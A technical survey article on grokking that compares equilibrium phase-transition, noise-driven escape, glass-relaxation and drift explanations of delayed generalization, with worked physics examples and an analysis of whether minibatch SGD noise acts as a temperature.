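# Equilibrium and non-equilibrium explanations of sudden transitions in neural network training

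## Grokking, phase transitions and metastable states: the background

Grokking is when a neural network fits its training data early but only generalizes much later, meaning that it answers correctly on examples that were absent from training. In most training, performance on the training data and on new examples improves more or less together. Because the late improvement can look like a sudden change of state, researchers have described it with terms from the study of phase transitions, but they disagree about which terms fit. Some treat the change as an equilibrium transition, like water freezing at 0 °C. Others treat it as a process in time and look for what delays generalization.

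### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) to fill in the tables of binary operations. Their best-known run used division modulo 97. Modular arithmetic works like a clock, here with 97 hours numbered 0 to 96, and x/y is the number z for which z times y equals x on that clock. Since y cannot be zero, there are 97 × 96 = 9,312 such equations. They trained the network on a random half and tested it on the other half. The network received each number as a symbol, with nothing in the input to mark 5 as the successor of 4. Guessing gives the right answer about 1% of the time.

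Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy improved very little until about 100,000 steps and approached perfection only near 1,000,000. The memorization plateau is the period when training accuracy is near perfect but test accuracy is still poor. The grokking delay is the number of steps between fitting the training set and generalizing to the test set, which was close to a million in this run. Even this standard example is only loosely "sudden", because the climb in test accuracy took several times as many steps as the flat stretch before it. The climb looks steeper on the usual plot because the time axis is logarithmic.

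Later papers often describe this run as modular addition with weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights, explained below). *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) is one example. Power and colleagues did train on addition too, and they used weight decay in most of their experiments, but this run was on division, and they left weight decay out to emphasize how late generalization can begin. An explanation that relies only on weight decay therefore needs something extra to account for this run.

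The amount of training data had a large effect on the delay. For the composition of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues measured the median time to 99% test accuracy at different training fractions. Between 25% and 30% of the table, each percentage point of data removed lengthened that time by 40 to 50%, or five- to eightfold over five points. The time needed to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps throughout. With plentiful data, the training and test accuracy curves ran close together, so there was little delay. On one polynomial, x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalized within the step budget, even with 95% of the table in training.

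Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method with no neurons. An explanation that relies on features specific to transformers can therefore account for only some cases of grokking.

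### Gradient descent, noise and weight decay

Training adjusts a network's weights w to lower the loss L(w), a number that measures how wrong the answers on the training data are. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this in small steps:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(\nabla L_B(w) + \lambda w\big)$$

Here ∇L_B is the gradient of the loss on a minibatch, a random sample of B training examples, and the learning rate η scales the step. Power and colleagues normally used minibatches of 512, so one pass over their 4,656 training equations takes about nine steps.

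The gradient on a minibatch differs at random from the gradient on the whole training set, and the variance of this error falls roughly as 1/B, where B is the batch size. A larger learning rate η amplifies the effect of the error. Many authors therefore treat η/B as an effective temperature T, though how closely minibatch noise resembles thermal noise is a separate question. Full-batch gradient descent is a useful control because it uses the whole training set at every step and so has no sampling noise.

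The term λw is weight decay. It multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, and in plain gradient descent it is equivalent to adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. With the usual settings of Power and colleagues, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a weight whose loss gradient is zero shrinks to about a third of its size in 1,000 steps. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each weight's step using its recent gradients, so the simple picture of the noise only roughly describes their runs.

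Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed for generalization, compared with most other changes they tried. Adding noise also helped, and they conjectured that SGD noise drives grokking by pushing the weights toward flatter regions of the loss. To support this, they report a Spearman correlation of about −0.80 between the sharpness of a solution and its test accuracy, across networks with different random starting weights. But this correlation was measured across trained networks, so it doesn't show what made the more accurate ones flatter. Their full-batch runs also generalized to some extent when the training fraction was high, so noise isn't necessary in every case.

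### Free energy, metastable states and glass

Supercooled water illustrates most of the physics that writers on grokking borrow. Clean water in a smooth bottle can stay liquid several degrees below 0 °C until a knock or a grain of ice makes crystals spread through it within seconds.

Ice has lower energy than liquid water but also lower entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside. Free energy combines the two as F = E − TS, where T is the temperature, and the phase with the lowest free energy is favoured at equilibrium. (At constant pressure the energy term is strictly the enthalpy.) Melting a mole of ice (18 grams) takes about 6,010 joules and raises the entropy by about 22 joules per kelvin, so the two phases have equal free energy at 6,010/22 ≈ 273 kelvin, which is 0 °C. At −10 °C ice has the lower free energy by roughly 220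 joules per mole, but the water in the bottle can still be liquid.

Equilibrium here means that the probability distribution over microscopic states, or over weights in a network, no longer changes, no longer depends on the starting point, and has no net flow of probability between states. Supercooled water fails the second condition because it is liquid only as a result of having started as a liquid. It is in a metastable state, which is a local minimum of the free energy that is not the lowest one and that the system can leave only by crossing a barrier.

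A toy free energy makes the remaining terms exact. Let m be an order parameter, a single measured quantity that separates one phase from another (density would do for water, since ice is about 8% less dense), and let a be a setting such as temperature:

$$f(m) = a\,m^2 - 2m^3 + m^4$$

When a is above 9/8, the only minimum is at m = 0. A second one appears at a = 9/8, near m = 3/4. At a = 1 the function equals m²(m − 1)², so the minima at 0 and 1 are equally deep, and below a = 1 the second is lower. This is a first-order transition, because the equilibrium value of m jumps from one separate minimum to the other. The minimum at m = 0 remains as a metastable state after the transition. The barrier around it shrinks from 1/16 at a = 1 to about 0.006 at a = 0.5 and disappears at a = 0. The point where the metastable state disappears is called the spinodal, and there the system no longer needs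 noise to leave m = 0.

Lowering a and then raising it again produces hysteresis. The system leaves each state late, so its state between the two end points depends on its history. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) find the same structure in linear networks of three or more layers, where weight decay plays the role of a. Two solutions have equal loss at a weight decay strictly below the value at which one of them vanishes.

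In a continuous transition, the order parameter grows smoothly from zero, with no jump and no trapped state. For example, with f = a m² + m⁴, the minimum at zero splits in two as a becomes negative, and the order parameter grows as √(−a/2). Strictly, singular behaviour occurs only in the limit of infinitely large systems, so a steep change that stays rounded however large the system becomes is a crossover rather than a transition.

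Supercooled water crosses the free-energy barrier to freezing by nucleation. Forming a tiny ice crystal lowers the free energy in proportion to the crystal's volume but raises it in proportion to its surface area, so crystals below a critical size shrink and larger ones grow. The first crystal above that size has to form by chance, unless dust or a grain of ice seeds it. The analogy with networks is weaker here, because neurons in a layer have no neighbours and a cluster of them has no surface. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) does refer to droplets, but it uses the term for a state in which a fraction of neurons are aligned with the target rule and the rest are not, and it sets the spatial picture aside.

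Cooling water at roughly a million degrees a second can prevent it from crystallizing. The water instead stiffens into a glass, a disordered solid whose molecules did not have time to form a crystal. In a process called glass relaxation, it then moves slowly toward equilibrium through many small rearrangements, rather than by crossing a single barrier.

When these ideas are applied to neural networks, loss corresponds to energy, the logarithm of a volume of weight settings to entropy, and some form of training noise to temperature. The choice of order parameter is less settled. Rubin and colleagues use the overlap between a neuron's incoming weights and the target rule. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, use test accuracy. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, reject test accuracy because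 it measures the network's output, not its internal representation. They instead measure how concentrated the variation in hidden activations is in five leading directions. These quantities need not jump together, so two papers can reach different conclusions about the order of a transition partly because they use different order parameters.

### A transition in a setting and a transition in time

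Work in this area tends to conflate two questions. The first is about a transition in a setting. If one trains a network until its state stops changing, then repeats this with slightly more data or slightly less weight decay, does the final state jump at some value of the setting? The second is why, in a single run with every setting fixed, test accuracy starts to rise at step 100,000 and not at step 1,000.

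Equilibrium theory applies directly only to the first. The toy function f(m) includes the setting a but no time variable, so it determines which minimum is lowest but not how long a system takes to reach it. Likewise, the energies and entropies of water can be used to calculate its freezing point, 0 °C, but not when a given bottle will freeze.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes Bayesian from dynamical transitions. Bayesian transitions are mathematically well defined and occur in the posterior, the probability distribution over weights given a prior and the training examples, as the number of examples grows. Dynamical transitions are sudden drops in loss during training, and the paper calls their formal status "elusive".

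The Bayesian case also explains why adding data can act like lowering a temperature. With n training examples, the posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(−nL), so a region of weight space with roughly constant loss L and prior volume V has probability proportional to V·exp(−nL). Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by n gives L − (1/n) log V, which is loss minus temperature times entropy, with temperature 1/n and entropy log V. Above some n, a small region with low loss can become more probable than a large region with higher loss.

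*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) merges the two questions when it summarizes Rubin and colleagues as showing that the minima exchange stability as "regularization strength or training time increases". Increasing regularization strength can cause this exchange, but training longer with fixed settings cannot, because it changes the weights and not the landscape.

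Rubin and colleagues are more careful. They train to equilibrium and study grokking as an effect of sample size, noise or network width. They connect this to grokking in the ordinary sense only by remarking that networks often behave similarly as functions of training time and of dataset size, with one-pass SGD as the example. In one-pass training each example appears once, so the amount of data grows with the number of steps, whereas a grokking run reuses a fixed training set. The longer the delay, the more often the run repeats the same data and the weaker the link becomes. At 512 examples per step, a million steps go through the 4,656 division equations about 110,000 times.

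Stopping runs too early can distort the measurement of a transition in a setting such as the amount of training data. Power and colleagues stopped training at 100,000 steps for most of their curves of accuracy against data, and their own division run would have counted as a failure at that point. A steep edge in such a curve may therefore mark where generalization becomes slow rather than impossible. Bi and colleagues come closer to the right measurement by averaging over the last stretch of each run, for 13 table sizes, 10 training fractions and 50 random seeds per combination. But their runs end by 40,000 steps, so a network still on its plateau then would be averaged in as if it had settled.

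An equilibrium transition can explain a sudden change during training if one quantity, such as the overall size of the weights, changes so slowly that everything else settles at each value it takes. Training then gradually changes a setting, and the network passes through the transition as a bottle of water does in a slowly cooling freezer. Anyone who claims this for a particular network has to show that the quantity changes slowly enough for the rest to settle.

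### Four readings of the delay

Rubin and colleagues give an equilibrium explanation, in which generalization appears when a change in data, noise or width makes a free-energy minimum aligned with the target rule as favourable as the one that ignores it. Ersoy and Wiesner propose activated escape, in which the network sits in a metastable state until minibatch noise carries it over a barrier, after a wait that grows exponentially as the noise gets weaker. Zhang and colleagues compare the network to a glass, in which fast early training acts like rapid cooling, leaving the weights far from equilibrium and slow to relax. Boursier and colleagues propose a deterministic drift that does not depend on noise, in which the gradient first brings the weights to a connected set of solutions that fit the training data, and weight decay then moves them along that set over a time of order 1/λ.

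The last three accounts give incompatible descriptions of the memorization plateau. Ersoy and Wiesner describe the network as sitting in a local minimum surrounded by barriers. Zhang and colleagues argue that the memorizing state is neither an equilibrium state nor a metastable one. In the drift picture, a path out of the plateau is open from the start, but the network moves along it slowly.

Authors do not always mean the same thing by "metastable". *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) describes grokking as escape from a metastable regime, in which a measure of curvature grows during the plateau until it reaches a critical level and triggers generalization. This resembles a state losing its stability, as at a spinodal, at least as much as it resembles a chance fluctuation over a fixed barrier. Ersoy and Wiesner allow that "grokking" may cover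 several distinct mechanisms that look alike on a plot of accuracy against time.

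## What each reading predicts

The four readings of the delay predict different results when an experimenter changes the batch size, removes the noise or repeats a run with new random seeds. The escape reading gives the most exact predictions, because physicists had worked out how long a particle stays trapped behind a barrier well before anyone applied the result to networks.

### Escape over a barrier

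Suppose a particle starts at m = 0 in the toy free energy f(m) with a = 1, where a barrier of height 1/16 separates two equally deep wells. The slope pushes it back toward the bottom of its well while random kicks, whose strength depends on T, knock it about. The Kramers–Arrhenius law gives the average time it takes to cross into the other well:

$$\tau = \tau_0\, e^{\Delta E/T}$$

ΔE is the height of the barrier above the bottom of the starting well, and T is the temperature. The prefactor τ₀ depends on the shape of the landscape. In one dimension, τ₀ = 2π/√(k₁|k₂|), where k₁ is the curvature at the bottom of the well and k₂ is the curvature at the top of the barrier. Here k₁ = 2 and k₂ = −1, so τ₀ ≈ 4.4.

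Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, explains the exponential as the result of repeated attempts to escape. After a short relaxation time, the particle's position in the well no longer depends on where it started, so each interval of that length is a new attempt, with a probability of success of about exp(−ΔE/T). At T = 1/80, ΔE/T is 5, exp(ΔE/T) is about 148 and the average wait is about 660 time units. Halving T raises ΔE/T to 10, exp(ΔE/T) to about 22,000 and the average wait to about 98,000. The law holds only when ΔE/T is well above 1. Otherwise the particle escapes while its position still depends on where it started, and no single escape rate exists.

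For networks, Ersoy and Wiesner take T to be proportional to η/B, which makes the logarithm of the escape time linear in B/η. If ΔE/T is 5, doubling the batch size at a fixed learning rate raises it to 10 and makes the escape time 148 times longer. Under pure drift, the same change does not affect the number of steps, because neither the average gradient nor the weight decay depends on B. Adam makes this contrast somewhat less clear, because it divides each step by a running average that is larger when gradients are noisy.

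Delays have to be compared in steps. Doubling B halves the number of steps in a pass over the data, so a delay that stays constant in steps doubles in passes. Changing η distinguishes the two readings less clearly than changing B, because halving η doubles the delay in steps under both. Drift moves the weights a distance proportional to η at each step, so it takes twice as many steps when η is halved. Under escape, the doubling multiplies the factor of 148.

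Minibatch noise is less uniform than the kicks in the toy example. In *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) found that near a minimum, the variance of the noise in each direction is roughly the curvature of the loss in that direction divided by B. They derived an escape time whose exponent also depends on curvature, so a network leaves a sharp minimum sooner than a flat one with the same barrier. The exponent is still proportional to B/η, so the batch-size test still applies.

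The Arrhenius relation would not hold under heavy-tailed noise, in which very large kicks are fairly common. According to *Metastable Behaviour of Small Noise Levy-Driven Diffusions*, the escape time then grows only as a power of the inverse noise strength, and depends on the distance to the edge of the well, not the well's depth. A network could therefore escape through noise and still fail the Arrhenius test. Xie and colleagues argue that minibatch noise is close to Gaussian, at least for batches larger than 16.

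Noise can also matter where there is no energy barrier. In *How to explain grokking*, Kozyrev (2025) starts from the fact that when a network has more weights than it needs, the weight settings with zero training loss form a connected surface. He proposes that the weights move randomly over this surface until they reach a wide region containing the general rule. The distance covered grows in proportion to the number of steps in steady descent, but only to the square root of that number in a random walk. If memorizing and generalizing require covering similar distances, the number of steps needed to generalize should be the square of the number needed to memorize. This fits Power and colleagues' division run, in which memorizing took 1,000 steps and generalizing took 1,000,000. But a single run is weak evidence for this relationship, which also depends on the assumption that the distances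 are similar.

Kozyrev's account predicts a much weaker dependence on batch size. The loss is the same everywhere on the surface, so the free-energy barrier is purely entropic, ΔF = −TΔS, and T cancels in the exponent ΔF/T. Batch size then affects the delay only through the speed of the random walk, so doubling B should roughly double the delay. But if minibatch noise is proportional to curvature, as Xie and colleagues found, it almost vanishes along a flat surface, where Kozyrev's account relies on it to drive the random walk.

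### How much the delay varies between runs

If a network has the same chance of escaping at every step, the share of runs still on the plateau decays exponentially:

$$P(\text{still waiting at time } t) = e^{-t/\tau}$$

The mean and standard deviation of this distribution are both τ. In a large batch of identical runs, 5% would escape before 0.05τ and another 5% would not have escaped by 3τ, which is about 60 times as long. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, cites a 1983 theorem by Day that the waiting times approach this distribution as the noise becomes weak.

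Waiting times are exponentially distributed only once the system has settled into its metastable state. The simulations in *Kinetic Turnover in the Early-Stage Nucleation of Multi-Shell Condensed Clusters* (2026) show a short incubation period with no critical events, followed by exponential waiting times. In a grokking run, the time needed to fit the training set would be part of the incubation period, so one should subtract it before comparing the spread of the waiting times with their mean.

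Drift produces similar delays across seeds, because the delay is a distance divided by a speed and neither varies much. For example, if weight decay has to shrink the weights by a factor of about 7.4 (e²), a 5% difference in their starting size changes the delay by only about 2.5%.

If the glass reading involves barriers of many different heights, solving the Kramers–Arrhenius law for the barrier height ΔE shows that by time t the system has crossed most barriers lower than T ln(t/τ₀). Each tenfold increase in time raises that height by 2.3T, so progress is logarithmic in time and a thousand times slower per step at step 1,000,000 than at step 1,000. Progress also depends on history, so two networks with the same settings and the same training loss can have different remaining delays if one went through a faster early phase. The spread between seeds should be moderate because the randomness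 of many crossings partly averages out. With 25 equal barriers in a row, for example, the standard deviation of the total delay is a fifth of its mean.

Such relaxation would look like a steady slope on the logarithmic time axis of most grokking plots. Grokking curves are flat and then climb, so the glass reading can explain them only if test accuracy responds sharply once the slow change has gone far enough.

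A wide spread in waiting times can occur without an energy barrier, so it is limited evidence for one. In *A spectral approach to the narrow escape problem in the disk* (2024), a particle has to find a small exit from a region with no energy barrier, and its waiting times also become exponentially distributed as the exit shrinks. *Exit time and principal eigenvalue of non-reversible elliptic diffusions* (2023) proves the exponential law for noisy systems with a net flow of probability, so the law doesn't show that minibatch noise behaves like thermal noise either.

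Copying a network halfway through its plateau and training each copy with a different random order of minibatches would be a sharper test than comparing seeds, because the copies start from the same weights and so don't differ in initialization. Under single-barrier escape, the standard deviation of the copies' remaining delays should be about equal to the mean, and the mean should be no shorter than it was at the start of the plateau. Under drift, the copies should all generalize at nearly the same step, and the remaining delay should be shorter the later the copies are made.

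### Nucleation and the size of the barrier

So far ΔE has been a fixed number. Whether it grows with system size depends on how the system's parts interact, and classical nucleation theory explains why.

Chakraborty's example is a square grid of magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. An external field h favours down, but the spins all start up. Each pair of unlike neighbours costs an energy 2J, and each spin that turns down gains 2h. A square patch of turned spins with side ℓ has 4ℓ unlike pairs along its edge and ℓ² spins inside, so its energy is

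$$\Delta E(\ell) = 8J\ell - 2h\ell^2$$

With h = 0.2J, the energy peaks at ℓ = 10, which makes the 10 × 10 patch the critical droplet, the counterpart of an ice crystal of critical size. The energy at this peak, 40J, is the barrier. In three dimensions, the barrier for a round droplet is proportional to the cube of the surface tension and inversely proportional to the square of the free energy gained per unit volume. This barrier grows without limit as the two phases approach equal free energy, which is why slightly supercooled water can stay liquid almost indefinitely.

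The barrier of 40J is the same on a grid of ten thousand spins as on one of a hundred million. The larger grid only has more places where a critical droplet can form. Rikvold, Tomita and colleagues, in *Metastable lifetimes in a kinetic Ising model*, simulated grids from 64 to 720 spins wide. When a single droplet converted the whole grid, the average lifetime was inversely proportional to the grid's area, and the spread was about as large as the mean. In stronger fields or on larger grids, many droplets formed at once, the average lifetime no longer depended on grid size, and the spread shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of independent regions. With 100 regions, the spread would be about 10% of the mean, so a narrow spread doesn't rule out activated escape.

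All of this requires locality, meaning that each unit interacts mainly with those near it. Mori, Miyashita and Rikvold (2009), in *Asymptotic forms and scaling properties of the relaxation time near threshold points*, study the opposite case, in which each of N spins interacts equally with every other. A turned spin is now unlike every unturned one, so a small patch has no interior where its spins are safe from the majority. Turning a fraction φ of the spins costs

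$$\Delta E(\varphi) = N\,\big[\,2J\varphi(1-\varphi) - 2h\varphi\,\big]$$

Ignoring entropy, the peak for h = 0.2J is at φ = 0.4 and the barrier is 0.32JN, which is 32J for 100 spins and 320J for 1,000. Doubling N has the same effect on the exponent as halving the temperature. More generally, *Metastability for systems of interacting neurons* (2020) gives the number of units the role that inverse temperature has for a single particle.

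Large systems of this kind almost never escape while the barrier is appreciable, so they change only when some setting reaches the spinodal, where the barrier vanishes. Mori and colleagues find that the delay at the spinodal grows as the cube root of N. Beyond the spinodal, the delay is finite even for infinite N and without noise, so the escape reading becomes a form of drift. This delay scales as the inverse square root of the distance past the spinodal. In a network trained with fixed settings, a slowly changing internal quantity, such as the overall size of the weights, would have to bring the network to the spinodal instead.

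It isn't clear what a droplet would be in a fully connected layer, where swapping any two neurons along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes. Droplets can form without strictly local interactions. *Nucleation for one-dimensional long-range Ising models* (2018) finds critical droplets of finite size when interactions weaken with distance as a power law. But a power law of this kind still requires a notion of distance, which images and text provide through the positions of pixels and words.

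A droplet might be a single neuron that aligns with the target rule largely on its own. Widening the layer would then leave the barrier unchanged, but the first alignment would come sooner because more neurons could align. A droplet might instead be a single learned feature. In Ersoy and Wiesner's linear networks, the loss splits into a separate term for each feature, so one feature can switch on while the others do not change, and the lowest barrier on that path does not depend on the layer width. A third possibility is a small coordinated change in most of the weights. This would resemble the critical droplet near the spinodal in *Spinodal-assisted nucleation in the two-dimensional q-state Potts model with short-to-long range interactions* (2021), which is a faint fluctuation spread over a large area.

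These candidates imply different effects of width on the delay, so experiments that vary width could in principle distinguish them. But widening a layer usually also changes the scale of the starting weights and how much the internal features move during training, and either change could alter the delay by itself.

### The tests side by side

The table gives the simplest form of each reading. The equilibrium column describes networks that have had time to settle.

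| Test | Equilibrium transition | Activated escape | Glass relaxation | Deterministic drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on η/B | Shifts the point at which the favoured phase changes | Log of the delay is linear in B/η | Less noise means slower progress, with no single barrier height | Steps unchanged when B changes at fixed η |
| Zero noise | Lowest-loss state is favoured, but a run may never reach it | Network never leaves the plateau | Network stops in a nearby minimum | Network still generalizes |
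| Spread across seeds | Small in the final state, except near the transition | As large as the mean for one barrier, small for many droplets | Moderate | Narrow, set by differences in starting weights |
| Hysteresis | None | Yes, and less of it in slower sweeps | Yes, depending on the speed of earlier changes | Only a lag, if there is a single valley |
| Dependence on initialization | None | Decides which well the network enters, but not the wait after that | Strong and long-lasting | Sets the distance to travel |
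| Effect of system size | Transition becomes sharper | Exponential delay if all units interact, shorter or constant delay with local droplets | Little once the system is large | Little once the system is large |

Several of these tests separate the readings poorly. A delay that shortens with more noise is compatible with escape and glass relaxation, but also with an equilibrium transition, because noise speeds up the approach to equilibrium. Evidence for a single barrier has to come from the exponential form of the delay, which takes a wide range of noise levels to establish. If the delay were proportional to batch size, a straight line fitted to its logarithm at five evenly spaced batch sizes from B to 2B would still have an R² of about 0.99.

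Hysteresis and dependence on initialization rule out a settled equilibrium but do little to distinguish the other readings, since any slow system lags behind a changing setting and retains traces of its starting point. Drift can even produce a lasting hysteresis loop if the landscape has two valleys, because without noise the network stays in whichever one it entered. A steady accuracy curve does not prove equilibrium. In Chakraborty's example, someone keeps adding a reactant to a beaker and removing the product. The concentrations stay constant even though there is a net flow through the beaker.

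Full-batch training is more informative when compared with a minibatch run at the same learning rate. If both generalize after a similar number of steps, escape driven by minibatch noise cannot explain that case. If only the minibatch run generalizes, pure drift cannot explain the result, but single-barrier escape, glass relaxation and Kozyrev's random walk all remain possible. Distinguishing among these three then requires runs at intermediate batch sizes.

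An equilibrium transition and activated escape can both be true of the same network, so no test can choose between them in general. A first-order transition creates the metastable state from which the network escapes. At the transition in the toy free energy, a = 1, the ratio ΔE/T is 5 for a particle that starts at m = 0 with T = 1/80. At a = 0.5 the ratio is only about 0.45, and the particle leaves almost at once. If a falls slowly from 1 to 0.5, the particle crosses at an intermediate value that depends on how fast a falls. The equilibrium calculation gives the value of a at which crossing becomes favourable, and the escape rate determines how long the particle then takes to cross.

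## Whether minibatch noise acts as a temperature

The escape law and the free energy both contain a temperature T, which most authors who apply them to networks take to be proportional to η/B. A short calculation gives this proportionality, but T acts as a temperature only if the noise also meets conditions that mostly fail in real networks. On the memorization plateau, the noise can also nearly vanish.

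### From a minibatch gradient to η/B

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on training example i, and ∇L the average of these gradients over all N examples. Their spread around the average is the covariance matrix

$$D(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top} - \nabla L\,\nabla L^{\top}$$

Averaging over B independently drawn examples divides this covariance by B. For example, with a single weight and four training examples whose gradients are 3, 1, −1 and −3, D is 5, and the gradient from a minibatch of two has an error variance of 2.5.

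Each training step therefore moves the weights by −η∇L plus a random kick with covariance η²D/B. Over n steps, few enough that ∇L and D hardly change, the steady part adds up to −nη∇L. The kicks are independent, so their covariances add up to nη²D/B. Now measure time as t = nη, so that the steady part is −t∇L whatever the learning rate. The accumulated covariance becomes t(η/B)D, because one factor of η has gone into the time and the other remains. For small η this gives a stochastic differential equation:

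$$dw = -\nabla L\,dt + \sqrt{\tfrac{\eta}{B}\,D(w)}\;dW$$

Here dW is Brownian noise, whose variance grows by one per unit of time in every direction. A particle that slides down the same landscape in a fluid at temperature T follows dw = −∇L dt + √(2T) dW. The two equations match if D equals σ² in every direction, and then

$$T = \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2B}$$

The temperature depends on both η/B and σ², the spread of the gradients. This spread depends on the data and the weights and can change a great deal during training.

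Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, multiply T by 1 − B/N when no minibatch contains the same example twice. For Power and colleagues' division run, with batches of 512 from 4,656 equations, this lowers T by about 11%, and at full batch it makes T zero. Musso (2020), in *Stochastic gradient descent with random learning rate*, derived a factor of 1/(1 − μ) for momentum μ, which carries part of each step over into the next, so the common setting of 0.9 makes T ten times higher. In his experiments on handwritten digits, runs with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum behaved alike if they had the same T. But runs can have similar training curves without reaching equilibrium, and Musso advised against assuming that training reaches it.

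### Conditions for a Boltzmann distribution

In thermal equilibrium, the probability of a state follows the Boltzmann distribution, p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/T), so it depends on the weights only through their loss. The free-energy arguments in the background section rely on this distribution. The equation for dw leads to this distribution if the noise is equally strong in all directions and at all points in weight space.

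Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out what happens near a single minimum when the noise differs between directions. They assumed Gaussian noise with a constant covariance D, steps small enough for the continuous equation, and a quadratic loss whose curvatures form a matrix A. The weights then settle into a Gaussian cloud around the minimum, with a covariance Σ that satisfies

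$$A\Sigma + \Sigma A = \frac{\eta}{B}\,D$$

When Mandt and colleagues ran SGD on a linear regression for wine quality, the prediction closely matched the spread of the weights. They also showed how to choose the learning rate so that the distribution of the weights approximates the Bayesian posterior. With one weight, their rule amounts to setting T = 1/N, the temperature of the posterior for N training examples. These results describe equilibrium inside one well, and the paper cites Kramers to justify assuming that the weights stay there.

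Suppose two weights have curvatures 1 and 100 and independent noise. The equation gives weight i, with curvature aᵢ, a variance of ηDᵢ/(2Baᵢ). In a thermal system at temperature T, the variance would be T/aᵢ, so each weight has its own temperature, ηDᵢ/(2B). If the noise variance is proportional to curvature, as Xie and colleagues found near minima, the weight with curvature 100 is 100 times hotter than the other.

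Noise that varies across weight space also keeps the weights from following a Boltzmann distribution. On a flat valley floor, for example, the noise variance might be twice as large in the left half as in the right. The loss is the same everywhere on the floor, so a Boltzmann distribution would be uniform, but the weights spend twice as long in the right half because they leave it more slowly.

Correlated noise can also produce a permanent flow of probability. Suppose one weight has curvature 1 and another has curvature 3, and the noise tends to push both up or both down together. After a push in either direction, the steep weight returns to zero first, so the path back bends clockwise on a plot with the shallow weight on the horizontal axis. The weights therefore circulate even while their distribution keeps a constant shape. Near a minimum, this circulation is absent only if AD = DA.

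### The noise in real networks

Chaudhari and Soatto measured D for small networks trained on images. Only 0.3 to 2% of its eigenvalues were distinguishable from zero, and those varied widely, so the noise was much stronger in some directions than in others. Some of this unevenness is unavoidable, because a covariance built from N gradients has a rank of at most N − 1. In the division run, the noise at any point can span at most 4,655 directions, however many weights the network has. The spectrum looked almost the same at 20%, 40% and 100% of training, which they took as evidence that D is roughly constant. This is weaker support than it appears, because matrices with the same eigenvalues can have different eigenvectors.

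They also proved that with unequal noise the steady-state distribution has the form exp(−Φ/T), where Φ is a potential that generally differs from the loss and can have its minima in different places. The proof assumes that a steady state exists and that the circulating part of the motion has no sources or sinks. If they are right, the barrier in the Kramers–Arrhenius law should be a difference in Φ, and the height of a ridge in the loss could predict the escape time poorly. The discrepancy grows with η/B, so networks trained at higher temperatures are also further from equilibrium.

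They looked for circulation directly by training a small network on downsized images of digits for 100,000 passes through the data and discarding the first 1,000. The weight changes contained slow oscillations, and the weights stayed correlated over very long times. Jitter in a single round bowl would show neither. But slow wandering along nearly flat directions would also produce long correlations, and the full gradient was still shrinking, by about a factor of three over the run. The experiment is good evidence against a simple thermal cloud but weaker evidence for closed loops. Circulation is also in some tension with Xie and colleagues' result, because noise exactly proportional to curvature would satisfy AD = DA and produce no circulation near a minimum.

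### Measuring a temperature

A fluctuation-dissipation test can measure a temperature without assuming a form for the noise. One records how quickly the weights lose correlation with their earlier values, C(t), and how far they shift under a small steady push, χ(t). In thermal equilibrium the two are related by

$$\chi(t) = \frac{C(0) - C(t)}{T}$$

so a plot of χ against C is a straight line with slope −1/T.

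In *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Mignacco and Urbani (2021) applied this test to a single-layer classifier that separates two Gaussian clouds of points. They worked in the limit of infinitely many weights and examples, where C and χ can be calculated from equations instead of simulated. When the clouds overlapped too much for a perfect fit, SGD reached a steady state and the plot was a straight line. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a tenth of the data in each minibatch, the temperature was 0.015, and it rose with the learning rate.

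A straight line does not establish equilibrium. In the example with curvatures 1 and 100, each weight would give its own straight line, with a different slope. Mignacco and Urbani's data clouds had equal noise in all directions, which favours a single temperature, but they still described the result as a non-equilibrium steady state. They also tested a variant of SGD in which examples stay in the minibatch for a while. With this variant, the line was straight only for time differences longer than the time examples stayed in the minibatch, so the temperature depended on the timescale, as it does in glasses.

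At a fixed step size, the temperature was highest for minibatches of intermediate size and lower for both small and large ones. Much of the apparent conflict with T ∝ η/B arises because the update in this experiment sums the gradients in the minibatch, while most training code averages them. If b is the fraction of the data in the minibatch, the variance of the sum is proportional to b(1 − b), which peaks at b = 1/2, whereas the variance of the average is proportional to (1 − b)/b, which always decreases as b increases. For the averaged updates used in grokking experiments, larger batches should still mean less noise, unless the gradients themselves change enough to reverse this effect.

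### Noise on the memorization plateau

When the clouds were separable and there was no weight decay, training reached zero loss and the measured temperature fell to zero. Mignacco and Urbani call this self-annealing. Their loss is exactly zero for any example classified correctly by a set margin. Once every example meets the margin, every gᵢ is zero, so D is zero and the choice of minibatch no longer matters.

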